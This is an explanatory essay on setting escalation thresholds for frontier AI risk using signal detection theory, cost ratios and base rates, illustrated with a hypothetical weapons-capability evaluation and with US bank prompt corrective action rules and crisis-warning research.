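# Setting and combining escalation triggers for AI when errors have unequal costs

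## What an escalation trigger decides and how its errors are weighed

An escalation trigger is a rule that a company or public authority sets in advance to tighten restrictions on an AI developer or model when a sign of danger crosses a stated threshold. The rule might, for example, halt training or delay a model's release. Bank supervisors, hospitals and public-health agencies have used similar rules for decades, but they are newer in AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that 16 companies committed at the 2024 summit in South Korea to state the point at which they would consider a model's severe risks intolerable without further safeguards.

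Suppose a developer has trained a new model and wants to know whether it could help a malicious user build a biological weapon. Nobody can observe this before it happens, so the developer tests the model on a set of questions and planning tasks and records a score. The score is an indicator, which is a measured quantity or observed event that people use as evidence of danger. The trigger is a commitment to act on the indicator, such as keeping the model inside the company if it scores above a certain level until stronger safeguards are in place.

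A trigger can make two kinds of error. If a harmless model scores above the threshold, the trigger raises a false alarm, which delays useful work. If a dangerous model scores below it, the trigger misses the danger, and the harm that follows may be impossible to undo. The hit rate is the share of dangerous cases in which the trigger fires, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases in which it fires.

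The best threshold depends on how well the test works and on two quantities that are not properties of the test, the base rate and the cost ratio. The base rate is the probability of danger before anyone reads the indicator. The cost ratio is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, and its size is in dispute for AI. A developer who knew all three could calculate the threshold.

### Overlapping evidence and a movable line

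The calculation comes from signal detection theory, which was developed in the early 1950s to pick electronic signals out of noise. Psychologists then applied it to perception and memory, and medical researchers used it to evaluate diagnostic tests. The theory starts from the fact that either state of the world can produce the same reading. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In its invented figures, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 is ambiguous.

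Scores on a weapons test have the same defect. A harmless model may score high because the questions leaked into its training data, and a dangerous one may score low because the testers never found the prompts that bring out the ability. More data does not eliminate the problem. CREATE (2022), a research centre on homeland-security risk at the University of Southern California, notes that however accurate the software that rates air passengers is, dangerous and harmless people overlap on its index, and somebody still has to choose a cutoff.

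Along a scale of evidence, harmless cases form a hump on the left and dangerous cases form one on the right. The trigger sets a threshold on this scale and escalates every case to the right of it. Moving the threshold left catches more of the dangerous cases but also escalates more of the harmless ones, while moving it right reduces both. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the bottom left corner, where the trigger never fires, to the top right, where it always does. A better test has a curve that bows further towards the top left.

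The usual measure of how good the test is, wherever the line stands, is d′ ("d prime"). It is the distance between the centres of the two humps, in units of their common standard deviation. At a d′ of zero the humps coincide and the test is worthless. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) shows why the quality of the test should be separated from the position of the line, using the example of two people who take a memory test for faces. One recognises 84% of the faces seen earlier and wrongly claims to know 16% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% and wrongly claims to know 50%. The first has the higher percentage correct, 84 to 74, but d′ is 2 for both because their memories are equally good and they have only put their lines in different places.

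People can easily make the same mistake with AI evaluations, confusing a moved threshold with a better test. A developer can advertise a test that catches 98% of dangerous models, but that figure means little without knowing what share of harmless models the test also flags. Improving the test raises d′, the measure of how well it separates dangerous models from harmless ones, and can reduce both kinds of error, while moving the threshold only reduces one kind by increasing the other.

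One practical reason to fix the line beforehand is that people set it inconsistently when left to choose. Swets and colleagues describe a 1970s US Air Force study in which technicians at 17 bases inspected 149 metal specimens for cracks, 121 of them using ultrasound and 133 using eddy-current displays. The technicians' false-alarm rates ran from zero to almost 100%. Accuracy also differed from base to base, but a spread that wide means that nobody was controlling how much evidence a technician needed before reporting a crack. Landy, in the handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory*, adds that people choose their line badly when one of the two states is much rarer than the other, as it is for most safety triggers.

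### The rule for placing the line

Suppose the developer has read the score and now puts the probability of danger at p. If it escalates, it pays the cost of a false alarm, C_FA, with probability 1 − p. If it carries on, it pays the cost of a miss, C_miss, with probability p. Escalating is the cheaper course on average when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FA,

and this rearranges to

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

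Each cost is how much worse the wrong decision turns out than the right one would have in the same circumstances. The right-hand side is the action threshold. It is 50% when the costs are equal and 1/101, or just under 1%, when the cost ratio is 100.

What remains is to translate a probability into a line on the test. Bayes' rule does it. The odds of danger after reading the score equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier that score is to come from a dangerous model than from a harmless one. Substituting this into the inequality gives the condition for escalating:

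likelihood ratio > [(1 − base rate) / base rate] × [C_FA / C_miss].

Swets and colleagues credit the formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. Landy sets out the steps and cites Green and Swets's 1966 textbook for the underlying idea of an ideal decision-maker.

The two brackets, error costs and base rate, tend to pull the threshold in opposite directions. In Landy's example of an airport baggage screener, a false alarm means a searched suitcase and an annoyed passenger, while a miss may mean a bomb on the aircraft. These costs favor a low threshold for searching a bag, but hardly any suitcase contains a bomb, which favors a high one. An argument based only on the stakes or only on how rare the event is leaves out half of the formula.

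Mammography shows how much the base rate can matter. Swets and colleagues compare two lines for reading mammograms. The stricter one finds 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women; the more lenient one finds 95 and wrongly flags 50. Moving to the lenient line therefore finds 15 more of every 100 cancers but wrongly flags 30 more of every 100 healthy women. In general screening, where they suggest that about 3% of women might have cancer, the formula implies that the move is worthwhile only if a missed cancer is at least 65 times as bad as a false alarm. With the same test and the same two lines in a referral hospital, where the base rate is 33%, it is worthwhile if a missed cancer is about 4 times as bad.

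### A worked example

For the weapons test, we can suppose for illustration that 2% of the models tested are dangerous and that d′ is 1.5. That level of accuracy is at least plausible. It corresponds to an area of about 0.86 under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfection, and the general radiologists in one study that Swets and colleagues describe reached 0.87 on mammograms with a statistical aid.

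The odds against danger are 98 to 2, or 49. At equal costs, the developer should escalate only on a score that a dangerous model is at least 49 times as likely to produce as a harmless one. Landy's formula for the position of the line, d′/2 + ln(cutoff)/d′, puts it 3.34 standard deviations above the average harmless model. Only about 4 in 10,000 harmless models score that high. But the average dangerous model scores only 1.5, so about 97% of dangerous models also fall below the line.

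If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the cutoff falls from 49 to 0.49 and the line moves down to 0.27. The trigger then fires on about 39% of harmless models and misses 11% of dangerous ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 models, 20 of them dangerous, with costs in units of one false alarm.

| Where the line stands | Dangerous models missed (of 20) | Harmless models stopped (of 980) | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
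|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never escalate | 20 | 0 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 3.34 | 19.3 | 0.4 | 19.8 | 1,935 |
| 0.75 (midway between the humps) | 4.5 | 222 | 227 | 675 |
| 0.27 | 2.2 | 384 | 386 | 604 |
| Always escalate | 0 | 980 | 980 | 980 |

With the threshold at 0.27, the trigger fires about 402 times, and about 96% of those alarms are false. This threshold still gives the lowest total loss of those available if the cost ratio is 100, because the 18 genuine alarms avert losses of about 1,780 units, while the 384 false ones add 384. Raising the threshold until most alarms are genuine would return the developer to the second row, where the total loss is more than three times as high, nearly all of it from misses.

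At a cost ratio of 100, the action threshold is just under 1%. The base rate of danger is 2%, so the developer should escalate before running any test. The test is still useful because a low enough score, one with a likelihood ratio below 0.49, brings the probability of danger below the threshold. A model that scores zero, the harmless average, has a probability of about 0.7%. The developer therefore needs evidence to stand down, whereas at equal costs it needed evidence to escalate. This switch happens whenever the cost ratio exceeds the odds against danger, which are 49 to 1 here. The same reasoning supports a rule-out standard, under which AI developers apply safeguards unless the evidence excludes the danger.

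That conclusion is quite sensitive to the base rate. If 0.5% of models are dangerous and all else is equal, the cutoff rises to about 2, the line moves up to 1.21, and the best trigger has a false-alarm rate of 11% and misses 39% of the dangerous models. The burden of proof also returns to those who want to escalate, since 0.5% is below the action threshold. Koessler and colleagues call current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, so they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards begin, and to use risk estimates to help set those thresholds. The bell curves of equal width are also a simplification, and Wixted notes that real ROC curves often depart from the shape they imply.

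Swets and colleagues argue that any threshold implies some structure of costs and benefits, so a developer can't avoid the question of costs by leaving them unstated. The implied costs can be found by running the formula backwards. Suppose the developer doesn't say how bad a miss is and simply decides to tolerate a false-alarm rate of 10%. In the worked example, that puts the threshold at 1.28, where the trigger misses about 41% of dangerous models. This choice is optimal only for someone who holds that a miss is about 22 times as bad as a false alarm. That figure may be right, but nobody can criticise or correct it if the developer never states it. Swets and colleagues observe that no court has ever said how many safe people a hospital should detain to avoid discharging one violent patient.

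### When danger is rare

The 2% base rate in the example is higher than in many safety problems, and the share of alarms that are true falls quickly as the base rate drops. The US Federal Aviation Administration once considered a detector for plastic explosives in luggage that would catch 95% of bombs and wrongly flag 5% of harmless bags. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate that it would produce 5 million false alarms for every bomb it found.

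The detector may still be useful despite so many false alarms. If opening a flagged bag cost ten dollars, each bomb found would cost 50 million dollars, much less than the loss of a full airliner. The difficulty would be searching one bag in twenty without bringing the airport to a standstill. Whether a detector is worth using depends on how much expense and disruption a false alarm causes, and pausing work on an AI model causes more of both than opening a suitcase.

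The formula also treats the cost of a false alarm as constant, but repeated alarms can change it. The best-documented example in Swets and colleagues' survey is cockpit warnings. Aviation officials asked whether pilots would keep responding quickly if only one alarm in 20 were true, and the aviation administration once ordered collision-warning devices on airliners shut down because they distracted pilots and controllers so badly. In the worked example, slightly fewer than one in 20 of the trigger's alarms are true. Inattention is less of a problem for a rule that takes effect automatically than for a buzzer, but the people bound by the rule can still press for exceptions or repeal. Where that is likely, a false alarm costs more than the delay it causes, and the threshold should be higher.

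A cutoff chosen for one setting can also be wrong for another. Manufacturers chose the cutoffs for early HIV tests when laboratories were screening donated blood, and didn't change them when doctors began to test people. Estimated infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. Swets and colleagues calculate that, with costs held constant, the best likelihood-ratio cutoff would fall from about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the clinic visitors. Similarly, a cutoff fitted to one generation of AI models may not suit the next, because the base rate of dangerous ability may have risen.

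Common measures of accuracy make all this harder to see. In the worked example, a developer that never escalates is right about 98% of its models. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (Nikolopoulos, 2025) shows that several standard scores, including plain accuracy, reward a threshold that drifts towards "never alarm" or "always alarm" as events become rarer, even if the forecasting model stays the same. Nikolopoulos proposes scores that keep the threshold between these extremes, arguing that in many high-stakes settings the cost of a miss grows as the event becomes rarer, roughly in inverse proportion to its probability. If so, the base rate nearly cancels out of the formula and the threshold can stay where it is. That may describe how supervisors react to a surprising failure, but it is less plausible for the harm itself, since an epidemic doesn't kill more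 people because it was improbable. A developer does better to state the cost of a miss explicitly and let the threshold change with the base rate.

### Rules with more than one indicator or more than one line

So far the trigger has had one indicator and one line. Most real triggers have more, and a few terms cover the arrangements.

A one-strike rule escalates when any single indicator crosses its threshold. A composite rule depends on several indicators together, through a count (three of five, say) or a weighted total. Hospitals have had to calculate how errors add up under both rules. A hybrid rule is a composite rule plus a short list of signs, each of which is enough to escalate by itself. In predicting violence by psychiatric patients, one candidate for such a list is a direct threat against a named person, which Swets and colleagues mention as too infrequent to include in the statistical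 scores.

A two-stage trigger uses a quick, sensitive test to decide whether to run a slower, more exact one. This suits rare dangers, because most false alarms then lead only to a second test. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI, with the amount of computing power used to train a model as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny. Training compute is a very imperfect guide to a model's risk, but a developer can measure it early and easily. The base-rate problem remains even with a second stage. In one estimate for company employees, about 0.3% of whom carried HIV, a person who tested positive on both the screening test and the confirmatory test had only a 13% chance of being infected.

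Hysteresis is a gap between the threshold for tightening restrictions and the threshold for relaxing them, so that a reading hovering near one value does not keep switching the restrictions on and off. It is used with an exit condition, which is what someone must show before a restriction is lifted.

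## US bank capital rules: how the fixed lines were set and what they missed

For more than thirty years, US bank supervisors have used an escalation trigger called prompt corrective action (PCA), a federal scheme that imposes set restrictions on a bank as its capital ratios fall below fixed lines. Capital is the owners' stake in the bank, its assets minus its debts. A bank with $100 of loans and $95 of deposits has $5 of capital, so it can lose $5 on its loans before it owes depositors more than it owns. Further losses fall on the Deposit Insurance Fund, the federal fund that repays insured depositors when a bank fails.

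### Why Congress made the restrictions mandatory

Supervisors could restrict weak banks in the 1980s, but they often waited. Economists call it forbearance when a supervisor delays or fails to act against a bank it has reason to think is in trouble. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that critics blamed regulators after the savings and loan crisis for failing to act promptly and forcefully.

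Waiting is expensive because a bank's owners have less to lose as their capital shrinks. Once almost all of it has gone, a risky loan may save the bank if it pays off, while the insurance fund bears most of the loss if it fails. Peek and Rosengren, two economists writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston in 1996, call such gambles "second bets". They describe PCA as a way to make supervisors step in before managers can place them.

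Congress created the scheme in the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991, and it is now in section 1831o of title 12 of the U.S. Code. The section's stated purpose is to resolve banks' problems at the least possible long-term loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund. That goal covers the fund's losses when a trigger misses a failing bank, but not the costs to a sound bank and its customers when a trigger leads supervisors to restrict it.

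### Five categories and what follows from each

The law sorts banks into five categories. eCFR's *§ 6.4 Capital measures and capital categories*, the rule for national banks in the government's online code of regulations, gave these lines in July 2026:

| Category | Total risk-based ratio | Tier 1 risk-based ratio | Common equity tier 1 ratio | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
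| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | below 8% | below 6% | below 4.5% | below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | below 6% | below 4% | below 3% | below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | |

The first three ratios divide capital by risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. They use different definitions of capital. Common equity is the narrowest, tier 1 adds some preferred stock, and total capital also includes items such as subordinated debt, which the bank repays only after its other creditors. The leverage ratio divides tier 1 capital by unweighted assets. The largest banks must also keep a supplementary leverage ratio of at least 3%.

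Banks in the top two categories face no significant mandatory restrictions, although no bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized. An undercapitalized bank must generally submit a plan for restoring its capital within 45 days, and its supervisor generally has 60 days to act on it. The supervisor may accept the plan only if its assumptions are realistic and it is likely to succeed. Until the plan is accepted, the bank can't let its average assets grow from one quarter to the next, and it needs permission to buy another company, open a branch or start a new line of business.

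At the next step down, the supervisor must take at least one action from a list. It must take each of three actions on the list unless it determines that doing so would not serve the law's purpose: making the bank raise capital or merge, limiting its dealings with affiliated companies, and capping the interest it pays on deposits. Senior executives can't receive bonuses without written approval. The same rules apply to an undercapitalized bank that fails to produce an acceptable plan or carry it out, so a bank can't delay the harsher measures by stalling.

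A critically undercapitalized bank needs approval from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, for any major transaction outside its usual business. After 60 days, it must generally stop paying its subordinated debt. Within 90 days, its supervisor must appoint a receiver to wind it up or a conservator to run it, unless the supervisor documents why another action would work better and the FDIC agrees. That decision expires after another 90 days unless the supervisor makes it again.

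The final deadline comes in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after the bank first crossed the 2% line. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized, on average, during that quarter, the supervisor must appoint a receiver, with a narrow exception for banks that are recovering. Once a bank falls below the line, the supervisor therefore has to justify in writing keeping it open, rather than having to justify closing it.

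### Several ratios, one kind of evidence

Under PCA, a bank drops a category if it breaches any one line. The statute defines a bank as undercapitalized if it falls short on any relevant measure, and the rule for national banks joins the ratios with "or".

A one-strike rule catches more when its indicators respond to different problems. PCA's indicators mostly don't, because capital is the numerator of every ratio, so a loss that the bank hasn't yet recorded makes them all too high. The ratios also tend to rank banks similarly. In *Capital Ratios as Predictors of Bank Failure*, Estrella, Park and Peristiani (2000) found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the leverage ratio and the tier 1 risk-based ratio, using about 62,000 annual observations of US banks from 1988 to 1992. A correlation of 1 would mean that both ratios put the banks in the same order.

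Supervisors also have evidence from examiners, who visit banks, read their loan files and rate them from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity. The overall rating was named CAMEL after these initials and became CAMELS when sensitivity to market risk was added. Under PCA, a supervisor may use this evidence to treat a bank as though it were one category lower if the bank is in an unsafe condition or has left a poor examination rating uncorrected.

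To use this power, the supervisor must give the bank notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The supervisor can't use it to put a bank in the critical category, and can lower a well-capitalized bank only to adequately capitalized, where PCA imposes no significant mandatory restrictions. The power is also optional, so it does little to prevent forbearance.

### Where the numbers came from

Congress set few of the numbers itself and left the rest to the banking agencies. It described most of the categories in words. For example, a well-capitalized bank "significantly exceeds" the required minimum, and a significantly undercapitalized one is significantly below it. Congress also asked for at least one leverage measure and one risk-based measure.

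The lowest line was the exception. Congress required the agencies to set it at no less than 2% of total assets and, subject to that floor, no more than 65% of the minimum leverage ratio. That minimum was 4%, so the agencies could choose any figure from 2% to 2.6%. They chose 2%, the most lenient.

The agencies set the other lines in 1992 and could base much of that work on existing standards. Estrella and colleagues explain that a bank counted as adequately capitalized if it met a leverage requirement and the minimums in the Basel Accord, a 1988 international agreement on bank capital. The trigger is still the same as the ordinary minimum. eCFR's *§ 324.10 Minimum capital requirements*, which applies to FDIC-supervised banks, has the same figures as the "adequately capitalized" row above.

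The Basel negotiators wanted a minimum that would suit banks with different mixes of business. Using that minimum as an alarm also means assuming that a bank that has just fallen below it still has time to recover. Only records of bank failures could show whether that was true.

The statute does not assign a cost to either error. Peek and Rosengren warned in 1996 that a higher line would catch more sound banks, tying up examiners and burdening the banks, but they had no estimate of the cost. The law has also produced more evidence about misses than about false alarms. Since 2014, an inspector general has generally had to explain what went wrong and recommend changes when a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million. Section 1831o requires no similar review when supervisors restrict a bank that would have recovered anyway.

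### How early the 4% line fired in New England

Peek and Rosengren tested the lines on New England's insured commercial and savings banks from 1988 through 1994. The region had a severe banking crisis in those years, mostly before PCA took effect, so they were largely testing what the trigger would have done. They looked only at the leverage ratio because banks did not report risk-based ratios before 1990.

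During the period, 136 banks fell below 4%. By then examiners had already given 103 of them an overall rating of 4 or 5, the two worst. Examiners downgraded 182 banks to a 4 over the same years. Only 15 of those were below the 4% line at the time, and more than two-thirds were still above 5%, the leverage line for a well-capitalized bank.

Being late matters most for banks that went on to fail. There were 77 of them, and almost any trigger would have caught nearly all of them eventually. The difference was in the warning time:

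| Trigger | Failed banks caught (of 77) | Caught more than a year before failure | Caught more than two years before | All banks that set off the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners' rating of 4 | 75 | 58 | 14 | 224 |
| Leverage ratio below 5% | 77 | 55 | 11 | 183 |
| Leverage ratio below 4% (the PCA line) | 75 | 40 | 5 | 136 |

The usual hit rate includes warnings that come too late for useful action, which are misses in practice. The 4% line caught 75 of the 77 failures, but 35 of those 75 banks failed within a year of crossing it.

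Raising the line to 5% would have flagged 47 more banks, of which 2 failed. It would also have given supervisors more than a year's notice of 15 more failures, at a ratio of three additional surviving banks flagged for each of those failures. That ratio may overstate the number of false alarms, because some of the surviving banks may have survived only because examiners intervened, and those shouldn't count as false alarms.

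The same figures show how combining the two kinds of evidence would have worked. Peek and Rosengren counted 157 banks that had both a rating of 4 and a leverage ratio below 5%. Requiring both signs would have flagged those 157, including 75 of the 77 banks that failed. Accepting either sign would have flagged 250, including all 77 failures. Requiring both therefore cuts the number of surviving banks flagged from 173 to 82, but misses two failures. It also loses some of the early warning that made the examiners' ratings attractive, because the rule can't trigger until the slower sign appears.

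Capital ratios lag because banks are slow to admit losses. A bank is supposed to set money aside for loans that may go bad, which reduces its capital. Peek and Rosengren found that many banks waited until an examination forced them to do this, and their capital ratios then dropped sharply. In 25 cases, a bank's ratio fell below 4% in the same quarter that examiners cut its rating to a 4. In New England, the share of banks with many bad loans had risen well before the share with low capital.

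Examiners' ratings could be out of date. Ten banks still had a good rating, 1 or 2, when they fell below the 4% line, and their last examinations were between five and eleven quarters old. Seven of the ten were examined again before they failed or changed hands, and all seven were downgraded to a 4 or 5. In these cases the capital line gave the first warning because examiners had not visited recently. The 1991 act made examinations annual, which should have reduced this problem.

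An earlier study, published by David Jones and Kathleen Kuester King in 1995, reached a similar conclusion for 1984 to 1989. According to Estrella and colleagues' summary, most troubled banks in that period would not have counted as undercapitalized under the new rules. Jones and King proposed correcting the ratio instead of replacing it, by deducting expected losses on loans that examiners had marked as weak and giving those loans a higher risk weight.

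### Both errors at each line

New England had an unusually bad crisis. Estrella and colleagues studied insured commercial banks across the whole country from 1989 to 1993. For each year, they compared a bank's capital ratios with whether it failed in the following twelve months. Their data contain 628 failures and 43,643 observations of banks that survived the year, so the base rate of failure was about 1.4%.

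The table gives their results for the leverage ratio. The last column, calculated from their counts, compares each line with one a percentage point lower. It shows how many more survivors the higher line flags for each additional failure it catches within a year.

| Leverage line | Failures within a year that it misses | Survivors that it flags | Failures in the second year that it misses | Extra survivors flagged per extra failure caught |
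|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33.0% | 0.5% | 79.6% | 1.1 |
| 3% | 20.9% | 0.9% | 70.1% | 2.6 |
| 4% | 13.7% | 1.8% | 57.2% | 8.2 |
| 5% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 42.4% | 20 |
| 6% | 4.8% | 7.3% | 27.1% | 72 |
| 7% | 2.1% | 19.1% | 14.8% | 302 |

Congress and the agencies stated no cost ratio, but the last column shows the ratios their lines imply, calculated as for the two mammography lines. Among these six lines, 4% is best for someone who thinks a miss is about 8 to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and 2% is best for someone who thinks it is about 1 to 2.6 times as bad.

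It is reasonable for the two to differ. A false alarm below 4% means that a sound bank has to write a plan and stop growing for a while, whereas one below 2% may mean that the government closes a bank that would have survived. Missing a failing bank is therefore less bad relative to a false alarm at the closure line, so closure should require stronger evidence. This is a good argument for having several lines, each with a proportionate response, even if the agencies never worked out the numbers.

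The best line also depends on the time horizon. For a supervisor with a cost ratio of 15, the best of the six lines is 4% for failures within a year and 5% for failures in the second year, because banks between 4% and 5% are much more likely to fail in their second year than in their first. Anyone who wants time to turn a bank around should give weight to the second year, which favours the higher line that Peek and Rosengren suggested.

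These figures are rough. A bank that failed in 1991 is counted as a survivor in 1989 and 1990, so some of the apparent false alarms were early warnings. Estrella and colleagues also left out banks that were taken over, many of which were in trouble. Their counts, like Peek and Rosengren's, come from years when examiners were already restricting weak banks.

They found that capital gave more early warning than the New England results might suggest. Two to three years before it closed, the typical failed bank had less capital than a comparable survivor. The crude leverage ratio predicted failure over one or two years about as well as the risk-weighted ratio, which did better over longer periods. Part of the delay therefore comes from the lines being set so low.

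Estrella and colleagues note that the two error rates are about equal at a leverage ratio of 5.75%, though they present this as an illustration and leave the trade-off to regulators. At a base rate of 1.4%, equal error rates mean roughly 70 false alarms for every miss. Economists who study banking crises have since chosen thresholds more directly, by assigning explicit costs to each type of error.

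### The failures after 2007

PCA was not tested much in its early years. According to GAO, US bank failures fell from 180 in 1992 to 4 in 2004, and none occurred between June 2004 and January 2007. Then more than 300 banks failed in under four years, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion. The fund's balance was negative $7.4 billion at the end of 2010.

The scheme's main purpose was to limit losses to the fund, and it did this poorly in the period GAO reviewed, from 2006 to the third quarter of 2010. Every bank that came under PCA for lack of capital and then failed caused a loss to the fund. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from banks that failed without going through PCA.

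The comparison doesn't prove that PCA achieved nothing. It covers only banks that failed, so it leaves out any that raised capital under pressure and recovered, and banks were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Regulators told GAO that the scheme had helped them close banks in an orderly way and had encouraged others to raise capital before they reached the lines. A study of failed banks would mostly miss the second benefit.

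Banks had also been late to recognize losses again. In its later work on the failures of 2008 to 2011, GAO heard that recognizing loan losses earlier might have softened the crisis. Banks had instead booked them in a sudden series of charges, which reduced their capital when they were least able to replace it.

GAO built a statistical model to see whether other signs would have helped. Measures of asset quality and liquidity turned out to be important predictors of failure. They were also better than PCA at picking out the banks that failed without ever coming under the scheme. GAO then surveyed 29 people from research, industry and the regulatory agencies, and 23 agreed that PCA needed changing. Their three favourite options were:

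- adding a measure of each bank's risk profile to the capital categories;
- raising the capital ratios that put a bank in each category;
- adding another trigger, such as poor asset quality or too many loans of one kind.

Adding a trigger would do the most to reduce reliance on a single kind of evidence, though GAO cautioned that it might be difficult to implement. GAO recommended that regulators consider all three options, especially triggers that would force early action, and the regulators generally agreed. U.S. Treasury's *Report to the Congress on Actions Taken in Response* (2012) records that GAO gave similar advice on credit unions, which have their own version of PCA. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of US financial regulators, sent Congress its own account of possible changes to the bank scheme in December 2011, according to CLMR's *Financial Stability Oversight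 Council Reports to Congress on Prompt Corrective Action* (2011).

### Silicon Valley Bank and the rules in 2026

The agencies have since raised some of the lines. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 208.43 Capital measures and capital category definitions* (2008), a well-capitalized bank needed a tier 1 risk-based ratio of 6%, and there was no separate test for common equity. The tier 1 line is now 8%, and there is a common equity test of 6.5%, so regulators adopted part of GAO's second option. They left the 5% leverage line unchanged, and the 2% line for critical undercapitalization is the same as in the 1990s. All the mandatory triggers in the rules are still based on capital.

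Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, was well capitalized by these measures and had faced no PCA restrictions when it failed in March 2023. It had invested heavily in long-dated bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Accounting rules allowed it to carry most of them at roughly what it had paid, so the loss didn't show in its capital ratios. When frightened depositors rushed to withdraw their money, the bank closed within days.

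This was the late-loss problem again, with bonds in place of loans. The Federal Reserve supervised the bank, and its version of the PCA rule, eCFR's *§ 208.43 Capital measures and capital category definitions*, includes a poor rating for liquidity or sensitivity to market risk among the grounds for a downgrade. But that power moves a bank down only one step, so Silicon Valley Bank would at most have become adequately capitalized, with no significant mandatory restrictions under PCA. Triggers based on quarterly capital figures, with responses spread over 45, 90 and 270 days, also suit a bank that weakens slowly and are little help in a two-day run.

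The agencies last amended the capital categories on 1 December 2025. A copy of the 2019 rule on LegalFix lists the supplementary leverage ratio as a separate measure for banks that belong to the largest international groups. The 2026 text omits that entry, but the ratio still applies, with a 3% line, to banks in the biggest size classes. A qualifying community bank can choose to use a single leverage ratio in place of all four tests of whether it is well capitalized. Neither the supplementary ratio nor the community bank option adds a new kind of evidence.

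### The case for simple lines

Peek and Rosengren suggest the examiners' rating as one possible trigger, which makes sense if examiners usually see trouble first. But supervisors decide the rating, and Congress made PCA mandatory because it did not trust them to act on what they knew. A supervisor who wanted to wait could put off the downgrade, and because ratings are confidential, nobody outside would notice. A published capital ratio gives supervisors less room to delay, which Peek and Rosengren cite in favour of their other suggestion, a 5% leverage line. That would remain a simple rule based on a public figure.

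Bank failures after 2007 support the concern. More than 80% of the banks that failed had been on a regulatory watch list, for over a year on average. Examiners had good information and the freedom to use it, but GAO found many cases in which regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or came under PCA.

The lines can also be defended as a backstop. Peek and Rosengren thought that, ideally, PCA would never bind, because examiners would already have acted. Estrella and colleagues similarly suggest that simple ratios, which take almost no effort to calculate, can back up more refined measures. A late trigger is acceptable in a backstop as long as something else fires earlier. GAO's evidence weakens this defence, because the earlier safeguard was discretionary and worked unevenly.

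Simple lines also depend on honest figures, which the bank itself prepares. The bank can delay admitting a loss. It can also raise its risk-weighted ratios without raising any capital by moving into assets with lower weights. Estrella and colleagues warn that new financial products may soon make even a well-designed set of weights obsolete. Even a rule that tightly binds the supervisor can therefore leave the supervised company some control over when it is triggered.

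On this evidence, the strongest reform is probably to combine the higher leverage line with a second mandatory trigger based on asset quality or liquidity. This would keep the public figures and add an earlier warning sign. It would also produce more false alarms, and none of these studies estimated their cost.

### How a bank leaves a category

PCA has very little hysteresis. A bank becomes undercapitalized when its leverage ratio falls below 4%, and adequately capitalized again when that ratio returns to 4% and its other ratios meet their minimums. The limits on growth, branches and acquisitions apply only while the bank is undercapitalized, so a bank near the line could in principle move in and out of these limits from one report to the next.

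Two provisions slow this down. First, any company that controls an undercapitalized bank must guarantee that the bank will follow its capital plan until it has been adequately capitalized, on average, in each of four consecutive quarters. The company's liability is limited to 5% of the bank's total assets when it became undercapitalized, or to the amount needed to meet the capital standards if that is less. Second, a bank under a written order to maintain a particular capital level can't be classed as well capitalized, the top category, until the order ends, however high its ratios.

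The conditions for exit from the lowest category are much stricter. A bank that is still critically undercapitalized after the final deadline can avoid receivership only if it has positive net worth and is substantially complying with an approved plan that requires steady improvement in its capital. It must also be profitable, or have rising earnings that its supervisor expects to last, and its share of bad loans must be falling. The heads of both the supervising agency and the FDIC must certify that the bank is viable and that they do not expect it to fail. This is the only part of the scheme where the law requires evidence about earnings and loans as well as capital.

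## Banking-crisis warnings: choosing a threshold from stated costs

Congress never said how much worse it is to miss a failing bank than to restrict a sound one. Economists who study banking crises, in which much of a country's banking system gets into trouble at once, have tried to state the costs first and derive the warning threshold from them. But they have much less evidence. Estrella and colleagues had data on hundreds of bank failures, while the main study of the indicator that regulators chose covers 36 crises over about half a century.

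### Why the noise-to-signal ratio favours silence

Early studies scored indicators by the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false-alarm rate divided by the hit rate. Kaminsky and Reinhart helped establish this measure in the late 1990s, in work on currency and banking crises. A lower ratio is better, and an indicator that fires at random has a ratio of 1.

The ratio is a reasonable check on whether an indicator contains any information, but a poor way to choose the line. Raising the line usually cuts false alarms proportionally faster than it cuts hits, so the ratio keeps improving as alarms become rarer. In the weapons test example, the line at 0.27 has a ratio of 0.44. The line at 3.34 has one of 0.013, which looks more than thirty times better, but it misses 97% of the dangerous models.

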